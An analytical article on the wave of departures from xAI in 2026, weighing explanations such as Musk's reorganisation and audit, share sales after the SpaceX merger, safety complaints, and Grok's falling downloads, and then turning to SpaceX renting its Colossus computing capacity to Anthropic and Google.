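| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Research | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | 10 February 2026 | His "next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Tension over demands to improve the models |
| Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 | – |
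| Zihang Dai | Senior technical staff | Around 10 March 2026 | – |
| Guodong Zhang | Led the Imagine team | 12 March 2026 | Musk had taken away his main duties |
| Manuel Kroiss | Led pre-training | March 2026 | – |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 | – |

Four of the 11 left in the year and a half or so before the merger, and seven left in the eight weeks after it. Wu and Ba had probably been thinking about leaving before SpaceX announced the deal, since they left only eight days later. Free Malaysia Today's *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) reported that half the company's founders, including Musk, remained by then.

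Kroiss and Zhuang both led pre-training, so the team lost two leaders within about two months.

Senior managers were leaving too. On 10 April, xAI reorganised its staff again. Anthony Armstrong, its finance chief, left, and Michael Nicolls, a senior vice-president at Starlink, became president. Armstrong was at least the second finance chief to leave in little more than a year. In February, Nolan had already listed another among the departures, along with the general counsel and the head of product engineering. In May, the company laid off about ten more people and restructured the Grok team.

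In November, the company laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The May count doesn't include these layoffs, which came six months later.

### Musk's reorganisation and the audit

Musk presented the first exits as his own decision. At a staff meeting on 11 February, the day after Wu and Ba announced they were leaving, he divided xAI into four groups: Grok's chatbot and voice, coding, Imagine, and Macrohard. He told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He also said that some people suit a company's early stages better than its later ones. On X, he wrote that the reorganisation had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people".

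This is partly true, because xAI did lay off staff that month. But Musk did not say who had resigned and whom he had pushed out, and "parting ways" could mean either. Electrek (2026) objected that losing nearly all the co-founders was a collapse of the founding team, not a natural evolution. That seems right by mid-March, when nine of the 11 had left. A company may well outgrow a few of its founders, but it is hard to believe that xAI outgrew seven in eight weeks, including the heads of its reasoning, image and pre-training teams.

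In a February column in The Information, Wayt wrote that when Musk focuses on a problem at one of his companies, he tends to fire people or make them miserable enough to quit. Wayt, who had recently reported that Musk was unhappy with Grok's progress, correctly predicted that more senior people would leave xAI.

The best-documented dismissals resulted from an audit in March. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026), Musk brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to examine the work of xAI's staff, and they dismissed several people whose work they judged inadequate. Musk was dissatisfied with xAI's coding products, which were behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the auditors paid particular attention to the quality of the training data, which they considered one cause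 of the delays. A coding model learns from examples of programs and solved problems, and it learns to write poor code if many of them are poor.

Zhang's departure shows why it is hard to divide the exits into firings and resignations. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Musk had blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and relieved him of his main duties. Zhang then told colleagues he was leaving and announced it on X. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, left at about the same time.

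A similar case at Thinking Machines shows that companies other than Musk's also have this problem. According to an OpenAI memo, Barret Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and she fired him that Wednesday. OpenAI had been planning for weeks to hire him.

On the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the ...". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported the post the next day. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that Musk compared the process to an earlier one at Tesla. The day before the post, Musk told a conference that xAI was "currently behind on coding", according to Woo and Wayt. He expected it to overtake its competitors by the middle of the year.

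The Next Web said Musk's admission that xAI was badly built supported the co-founders' decision to leave, because researchers have little reason to stay and rebuild a company when other labs will pay them very well. That is plausible for Kroiss and Nordeen, who left after the admission, but it can't explain the earlier departures. Musk may also have had his own reasons for the admission, since it put part of the blame on people who had just left and made their exits look more like part of fixing the company.

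Still, Musk's March statement that xAI's early stages had gone wrong is hard to reconcile with his February account, in which the people leaving had been right for those stages.

The reorganisation also disrupted the work it was meant to speed up. Musk had put Pohlen in charge of Macrohard, the project to build AI agents for office work, but Pohlen left within weeks. Macrohard then reportedly went on "pause", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Staff complained to the Financial Times that the upheaval was damaging morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential. Some of the later resignations may therefore have resulted from the earlier dismissals, which would make a precise split between the two less informative.

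By then xAI was trying to hire people it had previously turned down. Musk apologised on X to talented applicants who had not received an offer or even an interview, and said he would go back through the old applications. Recruiters were offering some of those candidates better financial terms than before, according to Babu. xAI would not have needed to do this if it only wanted a smaller research staff, so at least some of the exits had left gaps Musk wanted to fill.

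A SpaceX executive told staff in a memo that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Musk and at least one senior manager therefore agreed with many of the departing staff that xAI was behind, even if they disagreed about whose fault it was.

### Long hours and rival offers

The Financial Times reported that researchers also left because of burnout from Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands, and The Information named a culture of extreme overwork as a likely factor. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree with each other and with Musk's long-standing reputation, so there is little reason to doubt that the hours drove some people away.

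Long hours don't explain the timing nearly as well. Musk's companies were already demanding places to work well before February 2026, during the period when xAI was losing a co-founder every few months. Either the demands must have grown or something else must have changed. Both are possible, since Musk was pressing for better models, had sent in auditors and was preparing SpaceX to sell shares.

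Nolan also cited a Financial Times report that xAI staff disagreed about the pace of product development and about technical demands, and that Musk was frustrated that Grok's animated companions were used less than he expected.

Rival companies offered exhausted employees other jobs. The Next Web reported that Meta offered some leading AI researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly received $1.5 billion over six years to join Meta in October 2025. Meta and Thinking Machines offered substantial compensation, but nobody has published how much Meta paid the 11 or more people it hired from xAI. Most of them surely received far less than Tulloch, but even a small fraction of his package would have been hard to turn down.

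Where people went fits this explanation. Meta and Thinking Machines, the labs known to have hired the most people from xAI, were recruiting actively and paying well. But researchers at other labs could also get good offers, and the reports don't describe exits on this scale at all of those labs. Conditions at xAI probably determined how many people were willing to consider an offer, while the offers made it easier to leave and influenced where they went.

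Some people wanted to do something different. Vahid Kazemi, a former employee, wrote on X that AI labs were all building the same thing and that it was "boring", so he was starting something new. Another left to work on speeding up science, and a group of former staff founded Nuraline, which makes infrastructure for AI systems. Unlike most of the other explanations, these come from the people who left, but people might also give such reasons to avoid criticising a former boss in public.

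### How being able to sell shares makes it easier to leave

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which employees typically earn over several years. Those who leave early lose any shares they have not yet earned, which gives them a reason to stay. In a private company, even fully earned shares are often hard to sell, so employees may also have to stay until the company is sold or listed on a stock market to get much money for them.

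The merger weakened that second reason, because xAI's shareholders now held shares in a company that was about to go public. Under the merger terms, an engineer who had already earned 10,000 xAI shares held about $755,000 in stock in February. By the June sale, those had become 7,165 SpaceX shares worth about $967,000 at the June share price, and she would have owned them whether or not she was still at the company.

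Her reason to stay would be the shares she had not yet earned. If she was due another 10,000 xAI shares in equal parts over four years, she would receive about $242,000 a year at the June price. A rival could match that with an offer that is modest by AI research standards. Before the merger, she would also have had to worry about whether she could ever sell the shares she already had.

The invented engineer is a simplified case. The published reports do not include the terms of xAI's share plans, and some private companies let departing staff keep only part of what they have earned. SpaceX's shares started trading on 12 June, a month after The Information's count, so ordinary employees who left by May could not yet sell on the stock market, but they had the prospect of selling within months.

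In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published in The Verge in February, Field (2026) suggested that employees with shares now had more money to fund their own ideas. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarised this as several former employees "using money from the SpaceX merger" to start companies. That is a stronger claim than Field's, which she inferred from the value of the deal and had not heard from the new companies' founders.

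A coming share sale can also persuade people to stay, because anyone with a lot of unearned shares would lose them by leaving, just as they became easy to sell. In Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*, a mergers expert named Nary said that companies usually take steps to keep their most valuable people before a listing, and called the co-founders' departures far from conventional. The number of people who left a few months before the share sale suggests that they had already earned most of their shares, had better offers or badly wanted to go.

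The listing made more than 4,400 current and former SpaceX employees millionaires on paper, about 400 of them with shares worth more than $100 million, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese article about engineers who benefited from it. Many had probably worked on rockets for years and had nothing to do with Grok. The total includes former employees, so leaving SpaceX did not necessarily mean giving up the gains. For the xAI engineers who had stayed, cashing in was only a prospect in the spring and became possible in June, so the share sale would explain exits after June better than those in The Information's count.

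### Complaints about safety

Two former employees told Field that xAI had largely abandoned work on safety. One, who had left earlier in 2026, said many colleagues were disillusioned by the company's disregard for safety and its focus on sexual content. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. He said the company had let the safety team go and did little to review its models before release beyond applying basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. Musk's new organisation chart did not list a safety team.

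The other former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot. He said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Engineers released changes immediately, and for a long time no human reviewed them first.

Both men spoke anonymously and had been unhappy with the company they left, but other evidence supports much of what they described. The Washington Post's sources had also described a tiny safety team, and by February the company had lost Norman Mu, who led safety work on training and reasoning, and Vincent Stark, its head of product safety. In a farewell post, Mu listed the team's safety work, including xAI's first risk management framework and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

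Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety". He argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets in the world without a large separate safety department. MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reports that he called such departments at other companies "fake" and said they exist to "assuage the concerns of outsiders".

He denied that xAI needed a safety team, but not that the team had gone. A safety department can be ineffective if it has no power, and a company can make safety part of every engineer's job, but someone still has to check whether the engineers are doing it. Government agencies set safety standards for cars and license rocket launches, while xAI could release a new version of Grok without asking anyone's permission. The January images also suggest that xAI's engineers were not handling safety well without a larger team.

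Another former engineer, Devin Kim, made similar complaints in a lawsuit filed in California in June. Kim says that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If his allegations are true, people were losing their jobs over safety disagreements months before the merger and the image scandal.

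It is much less clear how many of the 50 left because of safety. Only one of Field's two sources described the concern as widespread, and the departing employees she quoted by name talked about new projects. Both anonymous sources also complained that xAI was always trying to catch up with its rivals. One said the company took almost no risks on anything untried. The other said that leaders disagreed about which features to prioritise and that infighting sometimes held up progress.

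People can leave for several of these reasons at once. A researcher might think the company is copying OpenAI, dislike the sexual content, work very long hours and have an offer from Meta, and leave without deciding which reason matters most.

### What SpaceX left out of its filing

On 16 June, four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, SOC Investment Group complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that SpaceX had not told investors about the departures. SOC advises pension funds connected with labour unions. Its letter concerned SpaceX's S-1, as amended on 3 June. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) covered the letter the same day.

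SOC objected that the S-1 did not mention the exits of most of xAI's remaining co-founders between February and late March, or Musk's statement that he was rebuilding the company. It pointed to the section on important events after the end of the financial year, where SpaceX had discussed the merger but not the departures that soon followed.

The group also asked whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for impairment. A company runs this test when something suggests that an asset may have lost much of its value. If the company can no longer expect to recover the value recorded in its accounts, it has to write the asset down and report a loss. SOC argued that the departures and Musk's words were reasons to run the test, and that SpaceX's filing did not discuss whether it had considered one.

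The complaint about disclosure is stronger than the one about impairment. Researchers are not assets on a balance sheet, so their departure causes an impairment only if it reduces the value of something that is, such as software or an acquired business. Under American accounting rules, a buyer also normally records a company under the same control at its existing book value, so there may have been much less to write down than xAI's $250 billion price.

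SpaceX did mention "changes in personnel" and reorganisation in its risk factors, as part of combining the businesses, and it warned that it depended on keeping skilled engineers. But these warnings could apply to almost any merger, and the filing did not disclose that every co-founder except Musk had left.

Most professional investors already knew about the co-founders' exits because the news had covered them for months. SOC was also an established critic of SpaceX and owned none of its shares. The SEC declined to comment on the company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

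SpaceX knew exactly how many of xAI's 200 or so researchers remained, how many had resigned and how many people were left on the pre-training team. Investors could not get these more useful numbers from the news, but SpaceX could have disclosed them in a few sentences in the filing.

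## Whether the product's decline and the departures were linked

Grok's problems pushed some people out of xAI, but the most important problem was its weakness in coding, not the fall in app downloads. All seven co-founders who left after the merger had gone before April, the month for which AppMagic estimated 8.3 million downloads. The evidence that the departures lowered downloads is even weaker.

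### What the coverage said about cause

Social Media Today came closest to linking the two. After giving the download figures, it noted that several top engineers were leaving in March when Musk admitted that xAI needed rebuilding, and said that the rebuild "seemingly isn't bearing fruit yet". This means that the new leadership had not revived interest in Grok, but not that losing the engineers had reduced it. The article blamed the fall in downloads on the limits on free use.

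Other coverage of the download figures did not mention the departures. The Journal's article, as Low reproduced it, mentions Musk's reorganisation but not the people who left. Krietzberg, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, discussed the fall alongside SpaceX's deal to rent a data centre to Anthropic, and considered whether Musk was abandoning the race to build leading models. Futurism attributed the small number of paying users to Grok's poor image and its low scores in reasoning and coding on LiveBench, a site that compares AI models.

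The stronger claims about cause date from March, before anyone had reported the fall in downloads. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*, wrote that Musk had raised the company's poor performance at a staff meeting, and that this led co-founders Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang to resign. Quiroz-Gutierrez described cause running the other way, writing that the loss of talent had stalled the Macrohard project. Both accounts could be right, but neither is about the phone app.

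Some articles only hinted at a cause. The headline of eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* put the exits next to the image scandal, although the article noted that none of the six had expressed hostility. One of them, Greg Yang, had left because of his health. Nolan was more careful, writing in February that the exact reasons were unclear.

### The two declines month by month

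The table combines the download estimates with the main product limits and the exits that have known dates.

| Month | Downloads of the Grok app | Limits on the product | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 11 million (Similarweb) | Image editing free on X, within daily limits | No co-founder left |
| January 2026 | More than 20 million (AppMagic); about 16 million (Similarweb) | 9 January: Grok's account on X makes images only for subscribers. 14 January: X announces a ban on putting real people in revealing clothing | Greg Yang |
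| February 2026 | – | No major new limit | Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, eight days after the merger; at least six other researchers around the same time; layoffs |
| March 2026 | – | From about 19 March: Grok Imagine closed to free users | Toby Pohlen, Dai, Zhang, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen; dismissals after an audit |
| April 2026 | 8.3 million (AppMagic) | Imagine closed to free users all month | Finance chief Anthony Armstrong |
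| May 2026 | – | No major new limit | Heads of coding, voice and world models; about ten people laid off; total since the merger passes 50 |

Only three of the six months have a worldwide download figure, and no single firm's estimates cover all three. This is far too little data to test whether downloads and departures rose and fell together. The order of events is more useful, because an event in April cannot have caused departures in February.

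The order of events is also only partly known, because most of the more than 50 exits that The Information counted by May have no public date. If they were spread evenly over the 14 weeks, about 20 people would have left after the end of March, including about five in May. The real pattern could be quite different, especially if the March audit led to many exits at once.

### Falling use as a reason to leave

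If falling use caused the departures, most of them should have come after the fall, and at least some of the people leaving should have mentioned it. The Journal published the April figure on 11 May, too late to have influenced almost anyone in The Information's count. Staff could have known about the decline sooner, because SpaceX can see its own downloads and active users every day.

But until the end of March, those internal numbers would mostly have looked good. SpaceX's count of people using Grok's features was still rising, as EconoTimes also reported. Staff may have noticed downloads dropping in late January as the image surge faded. But Wu and Ba, who ran research teams, seem unlikely to have resigned in February because downloads fell after an unusual month, when the number of users was still growing.

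Grok ranked second to ChatGPT in daily app users in January, but Claude had overtaken Grok by March. People who left in March could have seen this. The three team heads who left in early May could also have seen Grok's daily users fall in April, so they are the most likely to have reacted to falling use, though no published account says they did.

Falling use could also have made staff worry about their shares, but the merger made their wealth less dependent on Grok just as the exits accelerated. They now held shares in all of SpaceX, and the deal valued xAI at $250 billion of a combined $1.25 trillion. If xAI had become worthless, including its data centres and X, a SpaceX share would have lost about a fifth of its value. A fall in downloads of one app would have cost employees far less.

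The fear that Musk was giving up on leading models is a better reason for a researcher to leave, but the best evidence for it also came late, when SpaceX signed the Anthropic agreement in early May. In February, Musk was calling Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", so the people who left that month had little reason to expect him to rent the company a data centre. Even after the deal, Tejas Dessai of the investment firm Global X told Krietzberg that he would not call it a step back, and that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working".

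There is much better evidence that people left because Grok was not good enough. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* described engineers who had joined to work at the frontier and ended up chasing competitors. A former employee said that xAI worked very fast but never made a "step function change" over what OpenAI or Anthropic had released, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. These people were judging the models. A researcher can think a model is mediocre while its audience is growing, which was roughly Grok's situation in the first quarter of 2026.

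Two kinds of evidence could still support the idea that falling use contributed to the departures. A dated list of the 50 exits would show whether they accelerated in April, and people who left that spring could describe what they had seen in the company's internal figures. Without either, falling use may explain a few late departures but is a poor explanation for the rest.

### Lost staff as a reason for lost downloads

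How quickly a departure can affect downloads depends on the person's job. Losing an engineer who keeps the servers running or fixes the app can affect the product within days, whereas a pre-training researcher works on a model that the public will not see for months.

The loss of researchers is unlikely to have had much effect on Grok by April. Kroiss, who led pre-training, left in March. His absence could have delayed a future model such as Grok 5, the planned successor to the Grok 4 series, but that model would not have been ready by April anyway, so a delay would not explain that month's downloads. xAI was also still releasing new versions and had reached Grok 4.3 by April. The low scores that Futurism cited in May were for a model that xAI had largely built before the worst of the departures.

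The departures could have damaged the Grok app faster, but published reports do not record the signs one would expect in the weeks after the February and March exits, such as more crashes, slower fixes, worse app store reviews or cancelled features. Staff told the Financial Times that the upheaval was holding xAI back, which is good evidence that the work suffered, but they did not link it to the number of new users.

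Macrohard is the clearest case of an exit followed by trouble with a product. The company reportedly paused the project within days of Pohlen's departure, and Curry reported that Musk moved Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, to restart it. But Macrohard was still in development and was aimed at office work, so pausing it could not have caused the loss of millions of downloads for Grok, a consumer chatbot.

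The most suggestive coincidence is that free users lost access to Grok Imagine about a week after Zhang, who led its team, and his close colleague Haotian Liu left on 12 March. The loss of free access is probably one of the main reasons April's downloads were so low. Zhang might have defended free access if he had stayed, or the team may have been unable to meet demand without him.

There is no direct evidence for either possibility. Putting a tool behind a subscription is mainly a decision about money and computing power, and losing two researchers does not make it necessary. An xAI employee said the reason for the change was user growth. Musk had also removed Zhang's main duties over the coding product, which were unrelated to the limit on free images.

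The departures also have little of the fall left to explain. The end of the image surge accounts for the drop from January's downloads back to December's level. By the two December estimates used earlier, April's downloads were a further 2.7 million to 5.5 million lower. The closing of Imagine to free users and the rapid growth of Claude could well explain that further drop, and neither depends on anyone having left xAI.

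The departures probably had little early effect, but they could still have done harm later. The loss of most of a pre-training team would show up in late 2026 or 2027, as a missed release or a model that falls further behind. Results from that period are therefore the best evidence of the damage, though SpaceX had also bought Cursor by then, and the addition of new staff could have masked some of it.

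### Causes that could have affected both

If the product's decline and the departures shared a cause, the best candidate is xAI's decision to seek attention through sexual content, which came before both and appears in both the product's history and a former employee's account of staff discontent. xAI loosened its rules in 2025. The resulting images helped push downloads to their peak in January 2026, and the limits that followed made the app less attractive to some of the new users. The former employee told The Verge that many colleagues had become disillusioned with the sexual content and the neglect of safety.

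The disagreements predated the scandal. Bloomberg reported Devin Kim's claim that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he complained about safety. On 1 December 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) covered New Mexico's lawsuit against Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. The suit alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the company ignored warnings from staff. If the state can prove this, some people inside xAI foresaw the harm and could not stop it, which would be an obvious reason to leave. But the allegation is unproven, and it does not establish how many people left for that reason.

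Rushed releases similarly link the decline and the departures. Musk wanted speed above all, and engineers released changes to Grok with little or no review. This made the January images, and the restrictions that followed, more likely. It also meant long days, which several people gave as a reason for leaving. One co-founder who left in February listed his next priority as "sleep for more than 8h", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Touts xAI Rebuild as Founders Leave*.

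Weakness against rivals, which looks like the most natural shared cause, was two separate problems. Grok's poor coding angered Musk and led to the audit, and then to the dismissals and resignations of March. People who want an AI to write software mostly use it on a computer through specialised tools, so a poor coding model should have had little effect on downloads of a phone app. The app's problem was that ordinary users could choose ChatGPT, Gemini and, increasingly, Claude instead.

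The falling downloads and the departures have a common cause if Grok's models were worse than its competitors', and the scores Futurism cited suggest they were. But Futurism also noted that the most popular model is not always the most capable. Grok was not close to the best at coding in January, when its downloads were at a record, so model quality alone can't explain both the rise and the fall in downloads.

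Curry mentions another possible shared cause, an accusation that Musk asked engineers to manipulate Grok's answers to match his political views. This could plausibly have put off both staff and users, but there are no figures on how many it affected. Social Media Today suggested a broader loss of interest in X, which lost 11 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2025. Fewer people would then see Grok promoted on X, but the combined worldwide audience of X and Grok was still growing in early 2026.

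Terms such as "rushed" and "weak" make it easy to accept a shared cause too quickly, because they fit almost anything that goes wrong at a company. Surveys of people who stopped using Grok and people who stopped working on it could test for shared causes by showing whether their reasons overlapped, but neither survey exists. The evidence that sexual content was a partial shared cause is still fairly good, since it includes documents, dated product changes and testimony from former staff rather than the timing alone.

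### Share sales and rival offers

The fall in downloads and the departures could instead have been mostly separate. If people left for money and better offers, the departures should follow the merger and the share sale rather than Grok's popularity, many of those who left should have joined companies that pay well, and similar labs should be losing people too. The evidence fits the first two predictions reasonably well. Seven co-founders left in the eight weeks after the merger, and about 20 of the 50 who left joined Meta, Thinking Machines or Anthropic.

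The merger also changed what kind of company people worked for, which could have led some to leave regardless of how many people were installing Grok. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* reports that Vahid Kazemi, the researcher who found it "boring" that AI labs were all building the same thing, told NBC he had quit just before SpaceX bought xAI. He cited 12-hour days and suggested that the deal had made some employees reconsider, because a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company".

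Timing is the weak point in the explanation that people left for money. Most employees could not sell SpaceX shares on the stock market until at least June, and nobody has published a comparable count of exits for the summer. Meta was also making very large offers in 2025, when xAI was losing only one co-founder every several months, so something at xAI must have made people more willing to accept offers in early 2026.

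The Next Web went further, arguing that the main problems must have been organisational rather than financial, because everyone left while the company was gaining a $250 billion valuation and access to SpaceX's resources. That goes a little too far, since a high valuation can also make early employees rich enough to leave, but it is a good objection to the idea that the exits had nothing to do with conditions at xAI. TechCrunch made a similar point in February, in a passage Newser quotes. Several engineers had followed the co-founders out, and at least three were starting something together, which TechCrunch said suggested "deeper tensions".

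Outside offers and internal problems probably both contributed to the departures. The internal problems did not have to include falling downloads. Exhaustion, repeated reorganisations and frustration with the coding product are enough, and all three were present while Grok's audience was growing.

### A clearing-out before the rebuild

Defenders of the reorganisation instead see many of the exits as part of repairing the company. Guillermo Rauch of Vercel told the Journal he was optimistic that the reorganisation would make Musk's AI unit more competitive. Rauch believed that Musk does very well once he concentrates on a problem, and that Musk was now concentrating on this one. Rauch sees which models his customers' developers choose, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he was making a prediction and did not discuss the individual exits.

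Theo Wayt had described the same habit in The Information three months earlier, writing that people tend to lose their jobs or quit when Musk focuses on a problem. The two views are compatible, because Musk's attention may drive away many of a company's staff and still improve its products. The Next Web noted that Tesla was months from insolvency when it launched the Model 3 and that SpaceX's first three rockets failed.

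A deliberate clearing-out should involve dismissals based on a review of people's work, replacements for those who left, and eventually a better product. There is evidence of the first two. The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described co-founders as "pushed out" over the coding product, and the March audit led to dismissals. xAI then hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, which is consistent with trying to fix its coding tools.

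Other facts are hard to reconcile with a planned rebuild. Musk put Pohlen in charge of Macrohard in February, and Pohlen left within weeks. xAI reorganised in February, April and May, which looks more like repeated improvisation than one rebuild. Many of the people who left can hardly have been poor researchers, even if some did not suit Musk, because Meta and Thinking Machines were eager to hire at least 18 of them.

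The clearing-out account contains the best-supported link between product and departures. Grok was behind in coding, and Musk was unhappy about it and dismissed people or made it impossible for them to stay. In those cases a failing coding product did cause departures, but because Musk had lost confidence in the people who left, not because they doubted Grok.

The early results of the rebuild were mixed. Musk had predicted in March that xAI would overtake its rivals in coding by the middle of the year. In August he told the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that his AI company had "fallen behind", according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), which summarises an account by five anonymous insiders. Customers had responded well to Grok 4.5 in July, so the company had made some progress. But if Musk still needed to buy a coding company for $60 billion to catch up, the spring's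 departures had not fixed the problem that led to many of them.

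## Rented computing power, the Cursor purchase and later Grok models

In May 2026, SpaceX began renting computing power to Anthropic, one of Grok's strongest rivals, and by November that business was earning far more than Grok. SpaceX also bought Cursor. The Grok models released that summer were much closer to the leading models than Grok had been in the spring.

### The agreements with Anthropic and Google

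According to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*, the first agreement gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of computing power at Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre xAI had built to train Grok. The companies soon extended the agreement to Colossus II, a newer site.

SpaceX disclosed the price in its S-1 on 20 May. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 as the capacity came online. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is consistent with these terms, since the 35 full payments from July 2026 to May 2029 add up to $43.75 billion, excluding the reduced fees for the first two months.

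The deal then grew much larger. According to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, Anthropic disclosed in November, in the filing for its share sale, that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Together they were worth up to $120.5 billion.

Google is the other big customer. It agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026.

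| Agreement | Disclosed by | Monthly payment | Runs until | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as of May | SpaceX | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Nearly $45 billion |
| Anthropic, as of November | Anthropic | About $3.1 billion from full delivery, due in December 2026 | 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million | June 2029 | About $30 billion (33 payments) |

Anthropic's larger total only makes sense if much of the capacity is rented until about the end of 2029. At $3.1 billion a month, payments from January 2027 to May 2029 would come to about $90 billion, and Anthropic cannot have paid the remaining $30 billion of the total in 2026.

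*Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites the Times for a lower Google payment of roughly $800 million a month, but SpaceX's filing is the better source for what Google agreed to pay. At the filing's figure, the two customers would together pay about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

Google's price works out to about $8,400 a month per chip, or roughly $11.50 an hour. That is more than three times the $3.33 an hour SpaceX assumed when it estimated the size of the AI infrastructure market in 2030. Either SpaceX was getting an unusually high price in 2026, or it expected rents to fall sharply by 2030.

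Most of this money is not guaranteed. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027, but after that either company can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $19 billion for 2027 and nothing for later years. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, thought renting to rivals might be SpaceX's smartest move, but warned that this short exit clause could undo it.

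### Why SpaceX had capacity to rent

*Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors the arrangement let it "monetize unused compute capacity" while keeping the right to take it back for its own projects. But Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had been unable to make Colossus 1 work for its own models, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Engineers had tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away and found that data took too long to travel between them. The network equipment was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips.

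These faults matter much more for training a model than for running one. In pre-training, many thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so one slow connection or older chip can hold up all the others. Once a model is finished, a small group of chips can answer a user's question on its own. Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus to run models. Colossus could therefore be worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

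Both explanations could be true, because chips that engineers can't use efficiently are likely to sit idle. Weak demand for Grok may also have freed some capacity, especially after free users lost its image tool in March, but the accounts of the deal don't measure this.

Neither explanation fits the later agreements well. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it rented part of that site to Anthropic, and the newer sites use a single generation of chips. By October, Anthropic's planned monthly payment had more than doubled. By then, SpaceX was probably renting out capacity because the price was high, and not just because Grok couldn't use it.

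### A retreat, or a way to pay for better models

The rent can be read as funding for Grok. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* presented it as helping to offset the AI division's first-quarter operating loss of $2.469 billion. Even under the original terms, three months of rent came to $3.75 billion, more than that loss, but SpaceX has to pay for electricity and upkeep out of it.

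Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that an earlier draft of the S-1 put the cost of building the first Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and calculated that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in less than a month. That payback time can't be right for the spending as a whole, because the AI division made $7.7 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than six months of rent at $1.25 billion a month. The low figure per megawatt probably leaves out the chips, which are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

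Morningstar's other argument is better. If Grok were SpaceX's main advantage over its competitors, it would be very strange for SpaceX to rent one of them, Anthropic, the computers that train Grok. The deal suggests that SpaceX's main strength in AI is building data centres quickly, which it can profit from even if nobody uses Grok.

That is also the basis for calling it a retreat. A chip that runs Claude is not available to Grok, and as rents rose, using chips for Grok became much less attractive than renting them out. If all 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers paid $30 a month, SpaceX would receive $57 million monthly. It could earn the same by renting out about 6,800 chips at Google's price, which is 6 per cent of the number Google is renting.

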